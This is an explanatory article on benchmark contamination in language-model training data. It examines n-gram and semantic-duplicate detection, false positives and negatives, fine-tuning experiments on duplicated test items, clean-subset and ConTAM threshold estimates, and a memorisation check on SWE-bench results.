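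The team removed all splits of every benchmark, including training splits, because it also used some training items for evaluation. For DROP alone, it deleted more than 60,000 training examples. A lower DROP score afterwards may mean that the model memorised fewer test items or that it had less practice at that kind of question.

A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adapted decon for its six K2-Horizon models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports two main settings. The program looks for 8-token runs of a question instead of the default 5, and it deletes every document that scores 0.85 or higher. With decon's basic weights, a page that copied a question exactly but left out the answer would score 0.75 and stay in the data, unless the adjustment for length raised its score enough.

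The K2 team scanned all its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who evaluates the models on one of the other benchmarks should first look for leaked items, which is possible because the team has released much of its training data.

The highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, in a synthetic dataset that resembles instruction-tuning examples. Of the 37 datasets with any matches, 35 had rates of 0.01% or lower. Even so, the team removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. These totals exclude another 12,616 matches in the synthetic dataset and an Arabic corpus, which the team had not finished cleaning when it compiled the figures.

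MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the removed matches, while GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME mathematics competition had none. Some documents contained many test items. For example, 565 matches with a causal-reasoning test came from 32 documents. Most of the removed matches were near-exact copies, with about 172,000 scoring 0.95 or higher. The filter cannot find paraphrases or translations, so these counts do not show how common looser copies are.

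### False positives

A false positive is a match that would not help a model answer the test item. Stock phrases cause some false positives. *MiST* (2026), which describes training for cybersecurity models, uses a 13-gram filter that flags a training sample after a single match. Its index includes the tests' questions and answers and, for some tests, the instructions that precede every question. The filter could therefore flag a harmless sample that begins with the same instructions.

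Searches for test items produce many false positives on reading tests because the passages often come from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that in every overlap inspected for QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, GPT-3's training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. The search also flagged 25% of the items in a test of translation between German and English, but the matches OpenAI inspected were news snippets in one language, without their translations. In a test of reversing words, many matches were trivial pairs such as "kayak = kayak".

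Some flags in the same check were correct. The training data contained 132 problems from Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, though in a different format from the one OpenAI used in its evaluation. Developers therefore need to read a sample of the matches before interpreting a contamination rate.

Chance matches also become more likely as the corpus grows. Google's *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated OpenAI's check on a pretraining corpus almost five times as large, and cautioned that the larger corpus might produce more false positives.

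When developers filter training data, a false positive mainly means losing usable data, and the loss is usually small. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) applied several rules to 16 public reinforcement-learning datasets containing a total of 1.67 million mathematics problems. A rule that combined exact matching, 13-gram overlap and MinHash removed only 1,021 problems, or 0.06%. Even if most of those removals were mistakes, the developer would hardly notice the loss, though deleting whole books or a rare kind of problem could matter more.

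False positives can do more damage when the search is used to flag test items, because they shrink the set of items counted as clean. OpenAI's clean subsets kept only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 items and 638 of DROP's 9,536. A score on 38 items is a poor measure of the model's ability, and the few items with no match in the training data may be easier or harder than the rest.

A second check can rule out many accidental matches, such as a single phrase shared by two otherwise different questions. *MeditronFO* (2026), a pipeline for medical language models, first flags any training sample that shares an 8-gram with a test item. It then aligns the sample's tokens with the test item's and deletes the sample only if the two differ by no more than half on a normalised scale.

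### False negatives

A false negative is a leaked item that the search fails to find. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) points out that small edits are enough to cause one. A page might have "fourteen" instead of "14", a formula in different notation or an answer option in the middle of a question. Normalisation corrects such differences only if the programmer expected them.

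Short items are also difficult to find because they can have fewer words than the n-gram used in the search. "What is the capital of Australia?" has six words, so it contains no 8-gram. For most benchmarks, OpenAI left items of fewer than eight words out of its search. A shorter n-gram would find them, but it would also match many pages unrelated to the test.

Translating a test item removes nearly all the wording it shares with the original. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, notes that text matching can miss translated test items, which can still raise scores. For their own training experiments, its developers searched the English source documents for 8- to 13-grams from the benchmarks and removed the matches. This is sensible because an English question is much easier to find before translation than in 36 versions afterwards. But they did not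 filter the translated corpus they released, so its users have to check it themselves.

When a filter misses a leaked item, the model trains on it and may score too high. When the search is used to flag leaked test items, a missed item is counted as clean and raises the clean subset's score too. This shrinks the gap between the scores on the full benchmark and the clean subset, so the contamination looks less harmful than it is.

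Xin measured both false positives and missed leaks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. On three datasets set aside for the final evaluation, exact matching made no false removals but found only 7% of the confirmed leaks. Adding 13-gram overlap and MinHash raised this to 30%, but about 30% of the pairs flagged by the combined rule were false positives. On the other datasets, about 82% of the flagged pairs were false positives, so a rule that works well on one collection may do badly on another. The recall figures are probably too high, because Xin could count only leaks among candidate pairs from an earlier search.

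Some developers now use similarity only to shortlist possible matches. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia's engineers extracted the problem statement from each post-training sample and compared it with every benchmark question using two measures of similarity. A language model then checked each shortlisted pair, and the engineers removed the samples it labelled severely contaminated.

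Xin tested a similar approach in which a language model judged some of the candidate pairs. On three held-out datasets, about 98% of the pairs it flagged were real leaks, and it found about 98% of the confirmed leaks. Embedding similarity without a judge did much worse. In a reviewed sample, a cosine threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59 training problems, 52 of which were different from the test items they matched.

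That count depends on what a developer considers a duplicate. Xin's reviewers treated two problems with the same template but different numbers as distinct if their answers differed. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' broader definition, some of those 52 removals would be correct, because learning to solve one version may be enough to solve the other.

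## Duplicates that share no wording with the test item

The list-flattening problem described earlier is from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, and its semantic duplicate is from Olmo 3's training data. An n-gram filter would probably miss the duplicate because the two programs share so little text.

Researchers usually look for these duplicates in two stages, much as Nvidia's engineers did. They shortlist pairs by embedding similarity, then have a language model judge each one. Similarity alone is not enough, because when Spiesberger and colleagues examined the closest matches to programming problems, only 60–85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

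### Rephrased tests and copied programs

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* proposed this two-stage search in 2023 and showed by experiment why developers might need it. The researchers asked a language model such as GPT-4 to reword test items, and asked again whenever a standard detector could still match the new version to the original. They then trained models on the reworded tests. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B's score on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on solutions translated into C.

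The MMLU models were trained on the reworded test 16 times, which is an extreme amount of exposure. The result shows that a model can learn a test from paraphrases, but gives little idea of how much a few stray paraphrases would matter.

The researchers also compared detection methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each. They measured F1, which combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A 10-gram search scored 0 on the reworded pairs. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English paraphrases but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. The two-stage search scored at least 0.94 on both. However, random pairs are easy to reject, whereas in a real search the judge receives only pairs that the first stage selected as similar.

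The method found rephrased versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a large public collection of source code, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a public tuning set written by an OpenAI model. The overlap with CodeAlpaca could arise without anyone copying HumanEval, because a model asked for simple programming exercises will come up with many of the same ones.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared solutions instead of questions. For each MBPP and HumanEval problem, they slid a window over the training code and kept the 500 passages with the smallest edit distance from the benchmark's solution. They then ran those passages through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares the grammatical structure of programs and ignores the names of variables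 and functions. Dolos scored one pair of functions 93 out of 100 for similarity, although one checks whether all the numbers in a list differ and the other checks a property of a graph, because both compare a collection's length with its length after removing repeats.

This method found perfect matches in The Stack for 20.8% of MBPP's solutions and 18.9% of HumanEval's, although The Stack's builders had already filtered it against both benchmarks by string matching. StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 matched MBPP problems and 33.8% of the others.

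A gap like that could arise because common programs are easy. To check, Riddell and colleagues tested CodeGen-NL-16B on the same 104 problems. It had been trained on a different corpus, the Pile, which contained matches for only two of them. The model solved 11.5% of the 104, against 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the problems were not easy in general. The check works less well for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also had one in The Stack.

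### The search through Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text. Because Olmo 3's training data is public, they could embed a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of the data used to tune its Instruct version, about 350 million texts to compare with each test item. Gemini 3 Flash judged the candidate duplicates, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

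Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches. About 76% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a benchmark drawn from a programming-competition site, did too. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that a model must reason about.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers classified a sample of pairs by hand and had Gemini grade each pair ten times. Most categories had only about 20 pairs. The table gives the share of verdicts that counted a pair as a duplicate.

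| Human classification | Should count? | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same task in different words | Yes | 100% | 96.5% |
| Training task includes the test task | Yes | 70% | 83.5% |
| Training task covers only part of the test task | No | 4% | 5.5% |
| Unrelated tasks | No | 0% | 4.5% |

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that these errors make their prevalence figures too low, because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly reports. That doesn't follow for a figure that counts a problem if any of its 100 candidates passes. If the judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, an MBPP problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false hit. The second check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many of these errors, and the 4.5% rests on only 20 pairs. Still, the figures for the closest match alone,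 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces, are safer because they leave little room for false hits to accumulate.

The researchers also had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by the kind of duplication:

| Kind of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
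| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task that includes the test task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Filters that compare wording are unlikely to catch the largest category of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination methods described in nine model releases and found that all the named methods compare text. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions semantic filtering, and it gives no details.

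The search also found duplicates that an ordinary filter could have caught. The exact ZebraLogic copies mentioned earlier were in Dolci-Instruct-RL, the dataset for the model's last stage of tuning. ZebraLogic's puzzles ask who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on, and they vary in the number of houses and attributes. The copies covered about half of the 1,000 puzzles, but 70% or more of those with at least four houses and four attributes.

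Olmo 3 Instruct's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. Since the copies covered half the test, accuracy on those puzzles would have to rise by about nine points to account for the gain, which is plausible. But the previous stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, had raised the score by 10.4 points without any copies, so some or all of the later gain could be ordinary improvement. The copies also don't show that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't search most other models' training data for comparison.

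### Fine-tuning on duplicates

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues made some of their own and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on them. They used three benchmarks and a different recipe for each:

- For MuSR, they used its murder mysteries, in which a model must choose between two suspects. The benchmark's builders had generated each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could generate new stories from the same tree, or change the facts about the innocent suspect without changing the answer.
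- For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.
- For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrase the tasks and write new Python solutions, which they checked by running the benchmark's tests.

They trained models on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested them on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for the training. As controls, they trained other models on texts whose embeddings were similar to those of the test items but which were not duplicates, and they tested every model on a second benchmark from a supposedly related field. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

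| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Whole test | Seen half | Unseen half | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | – | – | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | – | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | – | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts | 68.6 | – | – | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | – | – | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | – | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
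| | Paraphrases | – | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | All three changes combined | – | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts | 22.9 | – | – | – |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | – | – | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | – | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | – | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | 48.8 | – | – | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on half the mysteries raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both halves, and it made no difference whether the model had seen exact copies or heavily altered versions. Its score on the second benchmark, True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, barely changed. The researchers call this shallow generalization: improvement on new items from the same benchmark, or reworded versions of old ones, that does not extend to other benchmarks.

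The worked solutions probably mattered a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on these mysteries, and models trained on its solutions reached about 86–88%. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the solutions, the models reached only 81–83%. This suggests that the models learned their teacher's way of solving such mysteries, and that any reasonable set of mysteries would have worked.

ZebraLogic fits the argument less well. Training on paraphrased puzzles added at most two or three points, and training on puzzles with all three changes made the model worse. By the paper's definition, a model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate can also solve the test item, yet this model seems to have learned little that it could transfer. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles.

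The experiment has two other weaknesses. Training on merely similar texts cut the score by 14 points, so fine-tuning itself may lower the score, which would make the untuned model a poor baseline. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many puzzles in the "unseen" half were already in its training data.

Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the second benchmark, by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on MBPP itself. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the exact sizes of these gains mean little. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by someone who worked on the model, describes HumanEval and MBPP as "pretty similar tasks", since both ask for a Python function that passes given tests. HumanEval may therefore have been too close to MBPP to serve as a control, but it is equally possible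 that the model became better at writing short Python functions, in which case the improvement was broader than the word "shallow" suggests.

The other two controls have the opposite problem. ARC-Challenge, the second control for ZebraLogic, consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice at logic grids to help with them. True Detective is about solving crimes, but it may be too hard to show a modest improvement in detective reasoning. Its makers called it "undoable for GPT-3", and Olmo starts at 28.3%. A better control would be about as hard as MuSR and require the same kind of deduction, but from stories written differently.

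### Why the clean subset does not reveal the gain

The clean-subset check compares a model's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged items. It assumes that a leaked item raises the model's score only on that item.

If a developer trained a model on exact copies of half of MuSR and correctly flagged every copied item, the model would score 87.6% on the whole test and 87.3% on the clean subset. Comparing these two scores would give an estimated contamination effect of 0.3 points. But the model scored 66.0% before fine-tuning, so training on the copies raised its score by more than 21 points.

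The 87.3% score is a fair estimate of how often the model would solve a new murder mystery from the same generator, since it comes from stories the model had not seen. But it is misleading as a measure of reasoning over long stories in general, which is what people usually want MuSR for. The clean-subset check can't distinguish between these two claims.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the result to question recent progress on benchmarks. Training corpora have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, so they probably contain many more texts that work like practice items for popular tests. The researchers call the resulting gains partly shallow but say explicitly that they are not illusory. The experiments make this a reasonable suspicion, but the researchers do not estimate how much of the progress such texts explain. Training on test items also does not always improve performance on new ones.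 *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* placed exact copies of a mathematics test in the pretraining data of small models and found that the gains came from memorisation.

### Runs at a "natural" rate

Training only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary tuning data. They chose the amount as follows:

1. For each MBPP problem, they took the most similar 0.1% of training texts and judged a random 100 of them.
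2. On average, 40 of the 100 were semantic duplicates.
3. Since 40% of 0.1% is 0.04%, they estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate a given test item.
4. They made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 texts into a set of 10,000, in place of ordinary examples.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models on the mixture and, for comparison, on clean data and on data with exact copies. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing scores about 50%. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows:

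| Model | Half of MuSR | Untuned | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 18–22 points on the seen half of the items and 13–19 on the unseen half are relative to the untuned models. Tuning on clean data also raised scores, so models tuned that way are a fairer baseline. Compared with them, semantic duplicates added 13–17 points on the seen half and 10–11 on the unseen half. These effects are still large, and they appeared in all three models.

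They also depended on repetition. After five passes, the duplicates had clearly raised the score on the seen half only for Qwen3.5-9B, from 55.4% to 70.4%. The other two models scored about the same on that half as after clean tuning. Ten passes expose a model to duplicates of each seen mystery 40 times, whereas pretraining usually goes through most of its data only once or a few times.

The bigger problem is that Spiesberger and colleagues measured the rate on MBPP and then applied it to MuSR, for which their own search had found no duplicates. MBPP's tasks include finding the volume of a sphere and picking out the even numbers in a list, and programmers write such functions all the time without having heard of the benchmark. The researchers chose MuSR because the lack of duplicates let them control the model's exposure, but it also means that the natural rate for MuSR was zero.

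The rate looks too high even for MBPP. At 4 in 10,000 for each problem, duplicates of the 257 test problems would make up about a tenth of all training texts, unless many texts matched several problems at once. The paper's appendix gives a much lower estimate of "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP problem. Among 350 million texts, that is at most about 3 in 10 million, or less than a thousandth of the rate in the experiment. The runs are good evidence that a training mix with 5% practice mysteries can teach a model to solve more of them, but much weaker evidence about what happens in an ordinary training run.

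### Where a duplicate ends and practice begins

The 76% figure for CodeForces depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. In the final check, the judge decided whether the training problem gives "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem. This standard is looser than requiring that someone who can solve one can solve the other. If only near-copies, paraphrases and translations counted, 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would remain.

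In one of the counted MBPP pairs, the test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training text asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same short algorithm solves both if one first replaces each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The training text is good preparation for the test item, but it does not teach this substitution, and noticing it is arguably the hard part.

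The earlier studies had the same difficulty. Dolos scored a program that counts values of zero or below as a perfect match for a task about counting positive numbers. Riddell and colleagues list false positives of this kind as a limitation of their method, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues have a category for opposite tasks with the same logic and count them as matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* describes a GSM8K test problem about a family's ages that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers, and leaves open whether that is contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* takes the broadest view of contamination and includes any related material that is enough to point the model to the right answer.

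A paraphrase of a test item and a similar exercise written independently can have the same effect on a score. Their origin matters for judging the developer's conduct, but someone interpreting the score mainly needs to know how much the training data resembles the test and whether the model's intended use resembles it too.

Flattening lists is part of a coding assistant's job, so a high MBPP score is informative even if the model was trained on such tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably aim to cover all common tasks in training, but ask those who take this view to say so openly. A developer who presents the same score as evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems has to show that the problems were unfamiliar. Filtering the training data can't ensure that for MBPP, because removing every text that teaches the same algorithms would delete much of the ordinary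 teaching material on programming.

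## Estimating the score gain from flagged items

Training a second model without the leaked items would show how much they raised a score, but for a large model that is expensive. Developers usually rely on the cheaper clean-subset check instead. Its result is the estimated performance gain. If *f* is the share of items that a search of the training data flagged,

estimated gain = score on all items − score on clean items = *f* × (score on flagged items − score on clean items)

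This resembles the first section's inflation formula, *c* × (*m* − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked items if it had never seen them. Nobody can observe that accuracy after training, so the check uses the accuracy on the clean items instead. This substitution is valid only if the flagged and clean items are equally hard.

### When flagged items are easier or harder than the rest

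Suppose a search flags a tenth of a benchmark and the model solves 60% of the clean items. The estimated score gain from the flagged items depends on how hard they are as well as on what the model memorised.

| Flagged items | Accuracy if never seen | Actual accuracy | Score on whole benchmark | Estimated gain | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier, exposure made no difference | 80% | 80% | 62% | 2 points | 0 points |
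| Equally hard, exposure helped | 60% | 80% | 62% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Harder, exposure helped | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 2 points |

The estimate is 2 points whether exposure helped the model or the flagged items were easy. If the flagged items are harder than the rest, their difficulty can completely hide a real gain.

When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it flagged 29% of the items, and the model scored 3 points lower on the clean subset. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier, since crowd workers had based some of them on web pages. It couldn't prove this, so it marked its PIQA results with an asterisk.

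A comparison model like this removes some of the bias. If it has not memorised the flagged items, its estimated gain comes only from their difficulty and can be subtracted from the suspected model's gain. Riddell and colleagues used the same idea when they tested a model trained on a different corpus. The correction is rough because a difference in difficulty does not affect all models equally. A model that solves 95% of the clean items can't do much better on easier ones, while a weaker model can.

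*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* compared more than 20 models on clean and contaminated items and found that they did not consistently score higher on the contaminated ones. Most models did best on items for which the search had found both the question and the answer. The paper treats this as proof that such leaks can severely distort an evaluation. But questions that appear online next to their answers may also be about better-known facts, and these items being easier could explain at least part of the pattern.

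### Choosing a threshold

Most matching methods give each test item a contamination score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its tokens that occur in matching text. The developer then chooses a threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed choosing the threshold by its effect on the model's score. They call their approach the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, or ConTAM. For each possible threshold they calculate

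*z* = estimated gain / (*σ* / √*N*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark, and *N* is the number of clean items. The quantity *σ* / √*N* is the standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation in the clean score. They pick the threshold with the highest *z*. If two thresholds give the same gain, this rule selects the one that flags fewer items, because a larger clean subset has a smaller standard error.

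In the example above, the score on the whole benchmark is 62%, so *σ* is about 0.49. If the benchmark has 1,000 items and 900 of them are clean, the standard error is 1.6 points and *z* is 1.2, below the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. With 5,000 items and the same share clean, the same gain of 2 points has a *z* of 2.8. A larger test makes the estimate less noisy, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from exposure or from easy items.

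The standard error also treats the clean subset as a fresh sample of questions, although it may be almost the whole benchmark. If a developer removed 100 of the 1,000 items at random, the average score on the other 900 would typically move by only half a point, but the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The test can therefore miss real differences when few items are flagged. Picking the highest *z* from many thresholds has the opposite effect, because a chance difference at one of them may look significant.

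When a search flags nearly every item, few unflagged items remain for comparison. If it flags 970 of 1,000 items, the standard error of the score on the other 30 is about 9 points, and only a gain of more than 17 points could be distinguished from noise. A benchmark that has leaked almost completely may therefore show no measurable gain. A benchmark with very few flagged items may also show none, because their small share limits how large the estimated gain can be.

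### What ConTAM found

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the overlap between a test item and the training corpus. They tested seven models on 13 benchmarks. Four of the models were Meta's Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile.

| Method | Score for each item | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
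| N-gram match | Share of the item's n-grams that occur in the corpus | PaLM |
| Token match | Share of its tokens that lie in any matching n-gram | GPT-3 |
| Token extend | The same, but a match may continue past a few differing tokens | Llama 2 |
| Longest match | Share of its tokens in the single longest match | New |

Token match and token extend combine all the matches for an item, even if they come from unrelated documents. Suppose one web page contains "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls" and another contains "rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" If we count words instead of tokens, the two pages together cover 16 of the baker question's 20 words, a score of 0.8. The leaked version that ends "before lunch" shares one run of 14 words with the question, so it scores 0.7. Longest match ranks them correctly, with 0.7 for the leaked version and 0.4 for the two unrelated pages.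 It also gives less weight to template phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball", which can match many documents.

Longest match found a significant gain on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, and for 54 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark within those ten. The other methods found significant gains for 33 to 37 combinations. Only longest match detected any gain on GSM8K, on MBPP or on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

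This method did worse than the other three on HellaSwag and, to a lesser degree, on PIQA. In both tests, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. A common phrase in the correct option could raise that option's probability even if the model has never seen the question. The other three methods count many such phrases as matches, because the researchers added the correct option to the question before searching. Singh and colleagues doubt that all of these extra matches should count as contamination.

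For almost every benchmark, matches of at least 8 tokens worked better than matches of at least 10, 13 or 20. On PIQA, an 8-token search of the largest Llama model's training data gave 67.9% of the items a contamination score above zero, against 33.8% for a 10-token search. The additional items raised the estimated gain, which suggests that searches for longer matches had missed leaks. The shortest length tested was 8, so an even shorter one might have worked better.

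Singh and colleagues also tried ignoring n-grams that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. These thresholds excluded items that contributed to the gain, so they recommend counting n-grams that occur even once. This result doesn't prove that a model can memorise a test item from a single exposure, because the corpus may contain reworded copies that the search missed. Allowing a few mismatched tokens within a match made almost no difference, because it raised the items' contamination scores but barely changed their order.

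The search flagged more than half of the items in 8 of the 13 benchmarks for the Llama 1 models, using the best method and threshold for each benchmark. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, had estimated gains of 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval. HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA each had gains of at least 10 points. The Pythia models' gains were mostly between about 2 and 8 points.

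Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated contamination because their matching rules missed too much. But the two largest estimates rest on very loose matches. The threshold for the 65-billion-parameter model on Big Bench Hard was 0.05, so a single shared run of 11 tokens was enough to flag a 200-token item. Big Bench Hard also consists of many different tasks, and if a phrase recurs in every item of an easy task, the search may flag the whole task. The resulting gain would mostly reflect the difference between tasks.

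ConTAM assumes that a better detection method finds a larger gain, so it could favour a method that just picks out easy items. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers should compare only methods that plausibly detect contamination. They also warn that ConTAM can't show that leaked items had no effect, because it counts matches without a gain as false positives. In SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and COPA, a test of cause and effect, up to half of the items matched training data, but no model showed a gain.

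Larger models gained more from flagged items in about half of the model-benchmark combinations. The main exceptions among the Llama models were HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA and TriviaQA, where the larger models already scored well and had less room to improve. This pattern does not show whether the gains came from memorisation, because if the flagged items were just easier, the gains would also shrink as a model approached a perfect score.

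### Llama 3 and Olmo 3

Meta used the same approach for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across three model sizes. PIQA and HellaSwag had high contamination and large estimated gains. For Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the contamination search flagged 52% of the items, but the estimated gain was close to zero. For MMLU-Pro, even high thresholds flagged so many items that Meta could not get a useful estimate.

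Natural Questions shows why a contamination rate should not be treated as a measure of score gain. The matches may have been harmless, or the models may have known the answers from other text. Llama 1 and Llama 3 are old models trained on old corpora, so their gains are weak evidence of the size of the problem in 2026, and such gains are still hard to interpret.

Retraining avoids the need for a clean subset. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's midtraining twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, once with the decontaminated data and once with the original data. Contamination raised the scores on some benchmarks but not on others. The model scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems either way, and it was already near the maximum on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD.

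Their filter flagged all of GSM8K as leaked, so the clean-subset check would have had no clean items to compare. Yet the model scored higher on GSM8K after training on the decontaminated data. Marin 32B's developers had seen the same effect in their own open model and attributed it to the leaked problems being in a different format from the test. A high contamination rate can therefore go with a lower score, at least when the model has learned to answer in the wrong format.

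### Memorisation on SWE-bench

Some developers now discuss contamination in a system card, the report they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has an unusually detailed section on contamination in three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model fixes real problems in public software projects. Because the projects are public, the training data may include the reference fix for each problem.

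Anthropic flagged problems by looking for signs of memorisation in the evaluated model's answers rather than by searching the training data. A Claude model compared each proposed fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the evaluated model had memorised the reference. It looked for distinctive comments and for copied code where other solutions were possible, with instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checked for copied comments. In one case, the evaluated model worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote helper functions identical to those in the reference fix.

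Anthropic flagged a problem if any attempt by any of the tested models looked memorised. It then recalculated the scores at every threshold, much as ConTAM does. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The last column of the table below subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead.

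| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest lead after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

The change in the lead equals one model's estimated gain minus the other's, so this comparison partly corrects for difficulty. That matters because the flagged problems seem to have been harder than average. As Anthropic added them back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Mythos Preview's estimated gain would therefore have been close to zero, even if the model had memorised some of the difficult problems. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern is consistent with memorisation, but a more capable model would also do better on hard problems without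 having memorised them.

Flagging problems that any model may have memorised can widen Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes the practice as conservative, meaning that it works against Mythos Preview. If only Opus 4.6 had solved a problem from memory, dropping that problem would lower Opus 4.6's score relative to Mythos Preview's.

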